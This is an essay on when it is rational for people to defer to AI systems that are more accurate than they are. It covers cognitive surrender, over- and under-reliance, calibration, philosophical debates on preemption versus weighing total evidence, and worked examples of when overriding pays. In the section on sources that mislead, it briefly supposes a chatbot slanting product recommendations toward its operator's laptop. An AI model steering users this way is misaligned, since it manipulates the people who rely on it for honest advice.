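# Deferring to more accurate AI systems: when it is rational and what it costs

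## What it means to defer to a more accurate system

A person defers to a source when they adopt its answer because the source gave it, not because they worked it out themselves. Patients defer to doctors, and clients to lawyers. AI systems now answer some kinds of questions correctly more often than the people who consult them, so psychologists, physicians and philosophers have begun to ask when a person should defer to an AI system.

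In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied people solving reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. They use the term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. Surrender is "not inherently irrational", they write, because deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best thing a person can do. But they also warn that "users may not know when or why they have deferred", and that the line between human and machine agency blurs. A person can therefore be right to follow a system and still lose track of when she is doing so.

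Following AI advice is usually rational, as Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) point out in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. So when people with access to an AI think less for themselves, an experimenter cannot easily tell whether this is a loss or a sensible division of labor.

### Kinds of deference

Deferring in belief means coming to think that the system's answer is true. Deferring in action means doing what the answer recommends. People often do one without the other. A nurse whose hospital requires staff to act on an automated alarm may start treatment while doubting the alarm, and a patient may believe a system's diagnosis yet decline the surgery it points to. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers, Raees and Papangelis (2026) make a similar distinction between trust, an attitude toward a system, and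 reliance, behavior that an observer can check case by case. They note that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. A system's accuracy bears directly on what a person should believe, but what she should do also depends on what she wants and how bad mistakes would be for her.

A person can also defer case by case or by a standing rule. A radiologist might decide scan by scan whether to accept a system's reading, or might adopt a policy of accepting its reading of every routine chest X-ray. The system's overall record is the right sort of evidence for judging the policy. Deciding scan by scan improves on the policy only if the radiologist can spot some of the scans the system gets wrong.

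People can also defer to a system without knowing it. A driver who follows a navigation app knows that the app chose her route, but someone who read an AI summary last week and now argues for its conclusion may sincerely think the view is her own. She may never have noticed that she was adopting it, or she may have noticed and then forgotten. Remembering an idea but forgetting where it came from is a failure of source memory.

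Cognitive offloading differs from cognitive surrender. Offloading means handing a task to a tool while still judging the result. The usual example is a calculator, which does the arithmetic while the person, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), keeps hold of the structure of the problem. In Shaw and Nave's scheme, a person who offloads keeps reasoning and uses the tool's output as one input. A person who surrenders may have a brief intuitive reaction before the tool answers, but doesn't deliberate or check the answer.

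Automation bias is an older term related to both. It refers to specific errors: acting on an automated aid's wrong instruction, or missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Shaw and Nave treat surrender as a broader disposition to depend on the system. Automation bias therefore always involves a mistake, whereas a person who surrenders to a good system will mostly get the right answer.

Surrender can be knowing. The definition in the original paper requires only that scrutiny be minimal, and *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), which concerns software teams, allows that surrender can be intentional. A programmer who accepts AI-written code unread to meet a deadline, for example, knows what she is doing. Nave himself comes close to equating surrender with unknowing deference in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), where he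 describes a person who adopts the AI's decision "without recognizing the transfer has occurred". The original definition is more useful because it leaves open whether people notice their surrender, which experiments can then test.

### What "statistically superior" means

A system is statistically superior to a person when it gives a higher share of right answers over a defined class of cases. A more demanding standard is lower expected loss, meaning that its errors do less harm on average across those cases. Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority for someone when it is much better placed than that person to get at the truth in some domain. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems could qualify, because a source must be reliable but need not have beliefs or intend to communicate them. He thinks few current systems easily meet the conditions.

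A recent example from medicine is Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which runs several AI agents as a simulated panel of doctors who question a patient, order tests and settle on a diagnosis. International Business Times UK reported in *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) that it correctly diagnosed 83.2 percent of 304 difficult cases, compared with 36.1 percent for physicians who could consult reference works. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3 and 46.8 percent. In forecasting, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in predicting world events, for the first time on September 5, 2026, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

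The words "over a defined class of cases" matter in both examples. The physicians in the Microsoft comparison were general practitioners and internists working alone. Cases this hard usually go to specialists or medical teams, which the study did not include, according to UA.News's *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. The result therefore gives a generalist a reason to defer, but does not settle whether a specialist should. In forecasting, AI systems have done well on ordinary questions, such as whether a party will win an election. They did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how the chance of a market crash will change if that party wins, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The experts cited in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought that AI systems still trailed the best human forecasters on conditional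 questions.

Counting right answers can also mislead when one kind of error is much worse than another. In an invented example, a doctor and a system each screen the same 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. A missed case does 20 times the harm of a false alarm, so a miss counts as 20 and a false alarm as 1.

| | Missed cases (of 100 ill) | False alarms (of 900 healthy) | All errors | Total loss |
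|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 5 | 90 | 95 | 5 × 20 + 90 = 190 |
| System | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 × 20 + 20 = 420 |

The system makes fewer than half as many errors as the doctor but does more than twice the harm. It has 15 more misses and 70 fewer false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a miss does less than 70/15, or about 4.7, times as much harm as a false alarm. The relative harm of a miss depends on the disease and the treatment and can't be determined from the system's accuracy score, so two users with different stakes can reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

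In real comparisons, a system that is better on average can also make fewer bad errors. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) graded answers to 150 primary-care cases and rated 20.7 percent of physicians' answers poor or very poor, compared with 4.7 percent of the Opus model's. The model's answers were also better on average.

### Following and overriding

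A system's advice is either right or wrong, and the person who sees it either follows it or overrides it by giving a different answer, so there are four possible outcomes. The percentages below come from an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), in which 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. The researchers picked the listings so that the AI's advice was right for exactly 75 percent of them.

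| | Person follows | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | Right answer: 54.2% | Under-reliance: 20.8% |
| Advice wrong | Over-reliance: 15.3% | Right answer: 9.7% |

Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Which looks like the bigger problem depends on whether each is measured as a share of all decisions or only of those where it was possible. In one study, under-reliance occurred in 20.8 percent of all decisions and over-reliance in 15.3 percent. But right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, and participants rejected only about 28 percent of the right advice while following about 61 percent of the wrong advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where teams answered quiz questions with AI help, under-reliance was more common even by the second measure. Teams missed 3.9 percent of their chances to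 gain from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had started out right.

Participants in the car experiment answered correctly 63.9 percent of the time. They would have scored 75 percent if they had followed every piece of advice, so they fell short of complementarity, in which a person and a system together do better than either would alone.

People can follow a system equally often and still differ in accuracy. Suppose a system answers two of three yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person follows it on two and overrides it on the other. She gets all three right if she overrides its mistake, but only one if she overrides a correct answer. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) uses these figures to show that the same rate of reliance can result in 100 percent or 33.3 percent accuracy.

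The table records agreement, which is not always deference, because a person might have given the same answer unaided. That is why 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed included designs in which people answer first, see the advice, and then may revise. The table also defines over-reliance as following wrong advice, whereas *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) defines it as trusting advice that is worse than the answer the person would have reached on her own. If a system gives a wrong answer to a question that she would have got just as wrong unaided, following it is over-reliance by the table's definition but not by the paper's.

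Rejecting a correct answer and acting on a wrong one rarely do equal harm. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) looks at community health workers who consult a chatbot. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. In other cases, rejecting a correct answer can be the worse error. A doctor who rejects an accurate diagnosis may lose a patient whom the system would have helped to save.

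### Calibration and independence

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often one is right. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70 percent of the days to which she gives a 70 percent chance of rain. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A system that is right nine times in ten and always reports 99 percent confidence is accurate but poorly calibrated. Its confidence is also the same for every answer, so it doesn't help the user find the wrong ones.

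The user's own calibration can also suffer. Marcoccia and her colleagues asked people about minor details in films, choosing details on which their chatbot nearly always failed. In the one study that measured confidence, participants without the chatbot and with no money at stake reported an average confidence of 29.6 and got 28 percent right, so their confidence nearly matched their accuracy. Those who could consult it reported 75.9 and got 10 percent right. The chatbot's bad advice explains the low score but not the rise in confidence.

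Two sources are conditionally independent if, given the true answer, the errors of one don't help predict the errors of the other. Suppose each source is right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions. If they are conditionally independent, both are right in 64 percent of cases and both are wrong in 4 percent, so when they agree they are right 64 times out of 68, or about 94 percent of the time. If one copies the other, they always agree, and they are right 80 percent of the time, the same as one source alone. Likewise, a doctor who confirms a system's diagnosis adds little if the two tend to get the same cases wrong.

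People do not reliably make this correction. Some participants in the used-car experiment saw two separate assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the overall advice was right equally often whether or not the two assessments matched. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was right, yet seeing it made participants more willing to follow the advice.

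### Three positions

On the preemption view, when a system is an epistemic authority on a question, a person should let its verdict replace her own reasons rather than add it to them. On the total evidence view, the verdict is one weighty reason among all those she has, and she should be ready to withhold deference when she meets a defeater, a consideration that removes or weakens the reason to follow the source in that case. Those who hold the third position may accept either rule as a way of getting right answers, but they also count losses that accuracy does not measure. One such loss, which worries Shaw and Nave, is that a person no longer knows when or why she has deferred.

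## The case for replacing one's own judgment with the system's

The preemption view draws most of its support from the track-record argument. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz devised it for practical authorities such as governments, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. Suppose a source is right more often than a person on some kind of question. If she always adopts its answer, she will be right as often as it is. In a survey of the debate, also titled *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) quotes Raz's version: "my rate of mistakes declines and equals that of the authority". If she sometimes keeps her own answer instead, she should expect to do worse than the source unless she is good at spotting its mistakes.

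Zagzebski concludes from this that authorities preempt. Baril's review of *Epistemic Authority* describes another feature of Zagzebski's view, content-independence, which means that a person's reason to follow the authority does not depend on what the authority believes. A driver who turns right because her GPS shows a right turn would have had just as much reason to turn left if it had shown a left. Zagzebski counts GPS devices and thermometers as authorities in this sense. She thinks people should treat a source as an authority when they conscientiously judge that believing it is more likely to give them the truth than working the question out themselves.

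Lange calls the version for machines AI preemptionism, the view that once a user recognizes a system as an artificial epistemic authority in some domain, its output there should replace her own reasons. He prefers to weigh the output with other evidence, but he grants that the track-record argument looks especially attractive for AI. Some narrow systems do not tire, lack human biases, and improve faster than a human expert can. He adds that they work free of social and economic pressure, which is doubtful because the companies that build them face both and decide how they are trained.

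Nick Bostrom applied the same reasoning to the most extreme case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*, he holds that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours.

### What overriding costs

Suppose a system answers 90 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 75 percent correctly, and their errors are independent. Multiplying their rates of right and wrong answers gives the share of questions that both, only the system, only the person, or neither would get right.

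| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 67.5% | 22.5% |
| System wrong | 7.5% | 2.5% |

The person and the system disagree on 30 percent of the questions, and the system is right in three quarters of those cases, or 22.5 percent of all questions. If the person always follows the system, she scores 90 percent. If she instead overrides it in a random half of their disagreements, each override replaces an answer that has a 75 percent chance of being right with one that has a 25 percent chance. She loses 11.25 percentage points where the system was right and gains 3.75 where it was wrong, so her accuracy falls to 82.5 percent.

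The result of 82.5 is halfway between the two accuracies, whether or not the errors are independent. The assumption of independence favors the person, because if she and the system tended to get the same questions wrong, they would disagree less often and she would be right in less than a quarter of their disagreements.

The person in the example could use her own judgment without losing accuracy if she weighed both sources perfectly. She would give the system odds of 9 to 1 and herself odds of 3 to 1, so she would side with the system in every disagreement and also score 90 percent. Her confidence would be better informed than that of someone who looks only at the system's record, who is 90 percent sure every time. She would be about 96 percent sure when she and the system agreed (67.5 out of 70) and 75 percent sure when they disagreed. The track-record argument is therefore a strong objection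 to mixing the two sources carelessly, but a weak one to weighing them perfectly. Psychologists began studying which of these approaches people actually take long before there were AI systems to consult.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' judgments of individual cases with predictions made by putting a few facts into a formula or table. The predictions were about outcomes such as whether a parolee would reoffend or a student would do well. Meehl found 16 to 20 usable comparisons, depending on how strictly one counted. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

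A 2000 meta-analysis of 136 such studies by William Grove and his colleagues found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than experts on average. Formulas were clearly better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were clearly better in 6 to 16 percent. The rest were roughly ties. A 2006 meta-analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and her colleagues also found a modest advantage for formulas.

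Some studies also let experts see the formula's answer before giving their own. In 1989, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl described one such study on diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction. The formula classified 83 percent of new cases correctly. Experienced clinicians with the same data classified 58 percent correctly, and 75 percent when they could also see the formula's conclusion. Seeing the conclusion helped them, but they would have done better by adopting it in every case.

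Meehl knew that a formula can miss something obvious. If it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight and we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2005), the philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout accepted that such cases exist, but argued that people who allow themselves exceptions find far too many. They advised people to keep to a formula that has proved more reliable than their own judgment, even when a case feels special.

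These results predate current AI systems. Most of the formulas used a handful of inputs, and each made a single kind of prediction, whereas a chatbot will answer almost anything, including questions on which nobody has tested it. So the studies don't show that any current AI system is more accurate than its users. The track-record argument depends on a different finding, that trained people who had a better source available often weighed it badly. More recent experiments test whether people weigh advice from AI any better.

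### Why her own reasons might count for nothing

A person's own reasons may still have weight even if always following the system is the best policy. In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014), Arnon Keren agrees with Zagzebski that an authority's belief preempts a person's own reasons, but thinks her explanation relies too heavily on Raz's theory of political authority.

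Constantin and Grundmann offer a different explanation in *Epistemic Authority: Preemption through Undercutting Defeat*. Suppose some objects look red to you, and then a reliable colleague mentions that they are under a red light. Their looking red is no longer evidence that they are red, because they would look red anyway. Philosophers say that the colleague's remark undercuts your evidence, though it isn't evidence that the objects are some other color. Constantin and Grundmann think an expert's verdict undercuts a layperson's evidence in a similar way, because it gives the layperson reason to believe that someone has already evaluated that evidence better than the layperson can.

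Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* illustrates this with Sara, a pupil whose teacher tells her about Einstein's discovery that there is no absolute fact about whether two events are simultaneous. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but Einstein had everyday experience too, and he was much better at judging what it showed. If Sara adds her experience to his verdict, she will end up at least slightly less confident than he was. She has every reason to think this difference is a mistake, since she has either counted the same evidence twice or weighed it badly.

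Grundmann limits this to cases where Sara has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that his verdict rests on matters outside his field, or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer. Even then, the verdict preempts only reasons within his field.

Lackey, the view's most persistent critic, points out in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021) that a layperson could keep her own reasons and still always reach the expert's conclusion, as long as she gave the expert enough weight. Hexsel defends the view in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, replying that this works for plain belief but not for degrees of confidence, which any additional reason will shift a little. Both points hold in the 90/75 example, where perfect weighing leaves every answer unchanged but changes how sure the person should be.

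As a compromise, Lackey also suggests following the expert unless one is sure the expert is wrong. Hexsel, following Grundmann, answers that laypeople are often sure but mistaken, and sometimes sure because they know so little. Bishop and Trout make the same complaint about broken-leg exceptions. In *Facing Epistemic Authorities* (2021), Grundmann also argues that the ideal of thinking critically about everything does social harm by helping conspiracy theories spread.

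The hardest test for the view is a verdict that seems absurd. Zagzebski allows a patient to stop trusting a doctor who tells her to take 4,000 pills, because the advice is outrageous. Grundmann thinks a preemptionist can't allow this. If the patient's own medical reasons have no weight, they can't overturn the verdict, just as looking at the red objects again can't show that the colleague was wrong about the light. He adds that some absurd-sounding claims are true. If a rope wrapped tightly around the equator were made 12 meters longer, it would sit about 1.9 meters off the ground all the way around, though most people expect almost no gap.

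On Grundmann's view, the layperson can still reject a verdict on grounds from outside the field, such as disagreement from other experts, a contradiction within the verdict, or a conflict with another discipline. She can also reject a doctor's claim that she is not in pain, because she knows whether she is in pain in a way that the doctor cannot. Apart from these cases and evidence that the expert has missed, the evidence she can still use is mostly about whether the source is reliable on this occasion. A chatbot user who finds an answer suspicious would therefore have a reason to check it elsewhere, but not to override it on the spot. A lawyer who doesn't recognize a case that the chatbot cites can look it up. The rule is riskier when the user has to act before she can check.

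### Reasons the system has missed

A layperson may know something relevant that an authority doesn't. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor dismissed the plan, said 5,500 feet was enough, gave him a different route and flew off without explaining. Bocheński followed him. Jäger thinks that Bocheński's reasons were probably good and that the instructor had probably never considered them.

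Constantin and Grundmann reply that an expert no longer has special authority on a question once a layperson can answer it by an equally good method. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, then on their view a layperson who sees no comet in a clear sky may trust her eyes. Jäger finds this odd because, by the same reasoning, the astronomer would also lose her authority if the layperson did see the comet and so confirmed the prediction. Under Grundmann's later, simpler condition, evidence keeps its weight if the layperson has reason to think that the expert missed it.

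Lange thinks that AI makes this problem worse. A system with an excellent record can seem infallible, and because users can't see how it reaches its answers, they may assume that it has taken their own reasons into account. People may well make this mistake, but a user often knows more about what a system has missed than a patient knows about what her doctor has missed. If a radiology model receives only the image, the doctor using it knows that it lacks the patient's history. Someone who types a question into a chatbot can reread it, add a fact she left out, and ask again.

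This helps the user but means the preemption view applies in fewer cases. A doctor seeing a patient in person nearly always has some evidence that the system lacks, so Grundmann's condition for preemption will often not be met. The view fits best where the person and the system work from the same material, such as a scan or a contract. Bishop and Trout likewise made their claim about formulas and experts that use the same evidence.

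### Sources that mislead

Lackey's problem of the predatory expert concerns authorities who abuse their position. One of her examples is an American gynecologist who sexually assaulted thousands of patients over 30 years. If such a doctor assures a patient that what he is doing is standard practice, he is making a medical claim, so on the preemption view she seems bound to believe him and set aside her own reasons for doubt.

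Hexsel replies that the view tells people to adopt what an expert believes, and this doctor does not believe what he is saying. His conduct gives the patient reason to suspect that he doesn't. Even without medical knowledge, she can also see that he would call the procedure standard whether or not he was assaulting her, so his assurance is not evidence either way. The reply seems sound to me, but it works only when the victim has some reason for suspicion.

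The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a chatbot recommends a laptop made by the company that runs it. A shopper who knows nothing about laptops can still see that it might have recommended that laptop even if another were better. But she has to know who runs the chatbot, because a slanted answer looks just like an honest one. If she doesn't know, she may have no evidence of bias, whereas the patient could go on the doctor's behavior.

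Lackey has also argued that preemption traps people who grow up among bad authorities. Someone raised by extremists will judge that extremists are the best guides to the truth, and will then set aside whatever reasons she has against them. Jäger notes that this objection works only if an authority is anyone a person believes to be better placed than she is. The extremists don't qualify if authorities must really be better placed, but he admits that this doesn't help a person who can't tell real authorities from apparent ones.

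According to Lange, it is even harder to tell with AI, because systems can shape what people see and believe without their noticing, and don't show the hesitation, self-doubt or open reasoning that help us catch out human experts. The second claim is out of date, since chatbots now often write out their reasoning and express doubt, although neither reliably shows whether the answer is right. Testers can also run a system on thousands of questions with known answers, which nobody can do with a charismatic leader.

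Lange's worry is more serious when many people use the same system. Grundmann relies on disagreement among experts to expose a bad verdict. If those experts all consulted the same system, they may all repeat its mistake, and a layperson who counts how many agree will be reassured for no good reason.

### Losing one's own grounds

Jäger and Katherine Dormandy object that preemption can leave a belief worse supported than it was before. Suppose a person believes something for a good reason and then learns that an authority agrees. Preemption requires her to hold the belief now only because the authority does. Dormandy argues that the two reasons together support the belief better than the authority's word alone, provided that they are logically independent and neither makes the other less likely. In the 90/75 example, the two together give 96 percent, compared with 90 percent for the authority's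 word alone.

Preemptionists answer that this counts the same evidence twice, because the authority has probably considered her reason already. Jäger replies that her having a reason is a different fact from an expert finding it persuasive, and he sees no obstacle to using both. I think this depends on whether her judgment carries information that the authority hasn't used. If their errors are independent, it does, and she is right to become more confident when they agree. If the authority has already taken full account of everything she knows, she can rely on its verdict alone.

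A person can replace her own reasons with an authority's judgment and still remember them. Zagzebski says she need not ignore them, and Grundmann says they remain in her mind but play no part in this verdict. Critics doubt that anyone can keep a reason in mind, think it a good one, and still not use it. Jäger also points out that good teachers want pupils to see which of their own reasons were good and which were not, rather than replace them all with the teacher's word.

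Lange believes that AI makes this loss worse, because many systems give answers without reasons. If a program outputs only a risk score, a doctor who defers to it gives up her own reasoning and gets no other reasons in return. A chatbot can explain a diagnosis and give her grounds she didn't have before, though its explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer. Either way, the objection is mainly about what she understands. She may be right just as often as before, so a preemptionist who cares only about accuracy can accept the loss.

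### Can a machine be an authority?

All of this assumes that a machine can be an epistemic authority. On the usual account, authorities know or understand more than the people who consult them, and AI systems may not know or understand anything. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) describes how the philosopher Rico Hauswald responds by changing this account, rather than denying that language models are authorities or granting that they have beliefs. He proposes that deferring to a system means treating its outputs as indicators of the truth that are strong enough to base a belief on, and that this is appropriate if the outputs are reliably connected to the truth.

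Mizrahi argues against Hauswald that language models are bullshit machines, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of bullshit as speech produced without concern for the truth, and that they cannot take responsibility for what they produce. Hauswald's reply in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective is titled *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* The question is fair. A thermometer has no concern for the truth either, and we trust its readings because they are nearly always right.

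*Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, 2024) also rejects machine authority, arguing that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. It adds that a person who has successfully made a system her own can form a hybrid agent with it, and that the hybrid can be an expert and an authority. This may help a patient decide whether to trust a doctor who uses AI, but it doesn't help the doctor decide what to do when she and the system disagree. We also can't assume that a hybrid will be more accurate than the system alone, since the people judging used cars did worse than the AI advice they were given.

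Other philosophers try to avoid the dispute. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that AI can be a source of authority without being an expert, and that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, proposes keeping the old concepts and reasoning about AI systems as if they were human witnesses, without claiming that they are.

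The track-record argument does not require the source to be an authority. It held for Meehl's formulas, some of which were tables on a sheet of paper. Jäger remarks that a source with 80 percent accuracy is not normally an authority for someone with 78 percent accuracy, because the gap is too small. But if that person can't tell which of the source's answers are wrong, always following it still raises their accuracy by two percentage points.

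Other defenses of preemption require more of the source. Keren argues that a speaker who tells us something invites our trust, and that accepting the invitation means lowering our guard and no longer relying on our own reasons. That seems to require a speaker who can take responsibility for the claim. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and colleagues, 2025) argues that machines cannot, and that their outputs justify belief only when people accept responsibility for them. A hospital or manufacturer might accept that responsibility.

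Constantin and Grundmann's argument requires a source that has taken in the user's evidence and weighed it better than she could, though the source need not be a speaker or have a mind. A formula with five inputs does not meet this requirement, however accurate it has been. The user may still do best to adopt its answer every time, but her own evidence should affect how confident she is in it.

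## The case for weighing the system's output with other evidence

The main mathematical support for the total evidence view is a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. It concerns someone who has to choose among several acts and can look at free evidence first. Looking lets her pick a different act for each thing she might find. She can also ignore the evidence and do what she would have done anyway, so looking cannot lower the expected value of her choice. Looking raises it if there is any chance that the evidence will lead her to a better act.

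In symbols, let P(e) be the probability that she finds e, and V(a|e) the expected value of act a once she has found e. Each maximum is over the available acts:

Σ P(e) × max V(a|e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × V(a|e)

The left side is the value of choosing after looking at the evidence, and the right side is the value of choosing before. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies two forerunners of the proof: an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

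Once a person has formed her own judgment, she can also use it as evidence without extra work, and it can be useful even if the system is right in most of their disagreements. Suppose a doctor and a system examine 400 patients, half of them ill. As in the 90/75 example, the system is right about 90 percent of the ill and 90 percent of the healthy, the doctor is right about 75 percent of each, and their errors are independent. There will be 60 patients whom the doctor thinks are ill and the system classifies as healthy. Only 15 of them are ill, so if the doctor only had to name the more likely answer, she should side with the system every time.

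But suppose the treatment is mild, and leaving an ill patient untreated does four times as much harm as treating a healthy one. Treating all 60 patients does 45 units of harm, and treating none does 60 units, so she should treat them. If she had looked only at the system's record, she would have put their chance of illness at 10 percent instead of 25 and sent them home.

Good's theorem holds for an ideal reasoner who gets evidence without spending money or time and has an exact probability for everything relevant. When she learns something, she adopts the probabilities she had already assigned on the supposition that it was true, and she picks the act with the highest expected value. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the result to people who are not certain of what they have observed. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, under the plausible existing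 theories of how people with imprecise probabilities (such as "somewhere between 60 and 80 percent") should decide, the result does not extend to them.

The theorem also concerns the value the person expects, not the value she actually gets. If she misjudges how often the system errs, or how often it errs on the same cases as she does, she will expect to gain from weighing both sources but may end up worse off.

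### Broken legs

Meehl's man with the broken leg is the standard example of evidence that a formula lacks. Suppose the formula gives a 90 percent chance, or odds of 9 to 1, that he goes to the cinema tonight. A new fact has to be more than nine times as probable if he stays home as it is if he goes to make staying home more likely than going, and a freshly broken leg easily meets that condition.

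Suppose we learn instead that he looked tired this afternoon, which is perhaps twice as likely if he is going to stay home. The odds that he goes fall to 4.5 to 1, or about 82 percent. The formula lacked this fact too, and it should lower our confidence but not change our prediction. Bishop and Trout complain that people who find too many exceptions treat weak evidence like tiredness as if it were a broken leg. Evidence that the system lacked is a reason to adjust its estimate, by an amount that depends on how strong the evidence is.

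### Lange's four exceptions

Lange turns the total evidence view into a rule for AI. A user should defer by default to a system that has earned the status of an authority, but should withhold or revisit her deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors
- a human expert or another system of similar reliability disagrees
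- the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider

If the user has evidence the system wasn't given, she can add it and ask again, or weigh it against the system's answer herself. Lange thinks his rule provides a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on morality, because someone has to notice when an exception applies. The user doesn't have to catch every exception. A hospital can program its software to reject scans from any machine the software hasn't been tested on. But often only the user knows what information the system wasn't given.

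In practice the rule is close to preemption, since Grundmann already allows most of the same exceptions. A preemptionist can also accept that repeated errors show that a source is not an authority. When no exception applies, under both views the user should adopt the system's answer.

The two views differ over how sure a person should be after deferring. Suppose a radiologist sees a tumor on a scan where the system finds none, and no exception to Lange's rule applies. By that rule she defers. But on the total evidence view her own reading still counts, so if the system is 90 percent accurate and she is 75 percent accurate, as in the earlier example, she should be only 75 percent sure that the scan is clear. That may be a good reason to order another scan, while a strict preemptionist would be 90 percent sure and might not order one. Lange's rule misses this difference because it covers only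 whether to defer.

The views can also differ after an exception applies. If two independent systems that are each right 90 percent of the time disagree on a yes-or-no question, their verdicts cancel out. A person who is right 75 percent of the time should then go with her own answer and be 75 percent sure of it. But if she withholds deference from a single system because she has some evidence it lacked, its answer may still be more likely to be right than hers.

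### When overriding pays

The person in the 90/75 example is right 75 percent of the time on average, but she will be surer of some answers than of others. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely before anyone examines the case, and that her errors and the system's are independent. When the two disagree, the odds that she is right are her own odds divided by the system's. If she is 75 percent sure, her odds are 3 to 1 and the system's are 9 to 1, so the odds that she is right are only 1 to 3. She should override the system only if her own evidence justifies being more than 90 percent sure, because only then are her odds better than the system's.

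A person who is much less accurate than the system overall can still pass this test on some questions. Suppose she is 95 percent sure of her answers to half the questions and 55 percent sure of the rest, and her confidence is well calibrated. If she keeps her answers to the questions she is sure about and uses the system's answers to the others, she gets 95 percent of one half right and 90 percent of the other. Her total is 92.5 percent, better than the 90 percent she would get by always deferring.

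Out of 100 yes-or-no questions, a person and the system disagree on 7.5 where the system is wrong and 22.5 where it is right. If she overrides the system in a share h of the first group and a share f of the second, she gains 7.5h correct answers and loses 22.5f. Her overrides increase her number of correct answers overall only if h is more than three times f.

In general, let the system be right with probability s and the person with probability p. If their errors are independent, the system is right and the person wrong with probability s(1 − p), and the reverse happens with probability (1 − s)p. Overriding pays only if

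h/f > [s/(1 − s)] ÷ [p/(1 − p)]

Overriding the system in some disagreements is more accurate than always deferring if the override rate when the system is wrong, divided by the rate when it is right, exceeds the system's odds of being right divided by the person's. Here that threshold is 9/3, or 3. The person who overrides only when she is 95 percent sure does so in 63 percent of the disagreements where the system is wrong and 10 percent of those where it is right. Her ratio is 6.3, so she does better than if she always deferred. Someone who overrides at random has a ratio of 1 and does worse whenever the system is more accurate than she is.

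The test is harder to pass when the system is more accurate. If the system were right 99 percent of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 33, so even a person who caught all its errors would do worse than if she always deferred, should she override more than 3 percent of the correct answers with which she disagreed. The test is also harder when the person and the system make the same mistakes. Suppose the system is still right on 90 questions out of 100 and the person on 75, but she is right on only 2.5 of the 10 that it misses. The system is then right on 17.5 of their 20 disagreements, and the ratio she needs rises from 3 to 7. If wrongly overriding the system does twice as much harm as wrongly following it, the required ratio doubles.

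### Deferring to an expert who lacks some of the evidence

The simplest philosophical principle for treating a source as an expert is to adopt its probabilities as your own. If you learn only that an expert forecaster puts the chance of rain at 70 percent, you should too. Haim Gaifman set out a version of this idea in 1988, and philosophers now call principles of this kind Reflection.

Someone with evidence of her own should not always match the expert. When the system in the 90/75 example disagrees with the person, it may correctly report that its answers are 90 percent likely to be right, yet she should be only 75 percent sure of this one. She can still defer by adopting the probability the system would give if it also had her evidence. The philosopher Ned Hall calls a source that deserves this kind of deference an analyst expert, because it is good at judging what evidence supports, whether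 or not it has more evidence than other people. A chatbot user can often find this probability by typing in the missing fact. If the system is a formula that accepts only five inputs, the user has to estimate the effect of a sixth herself.

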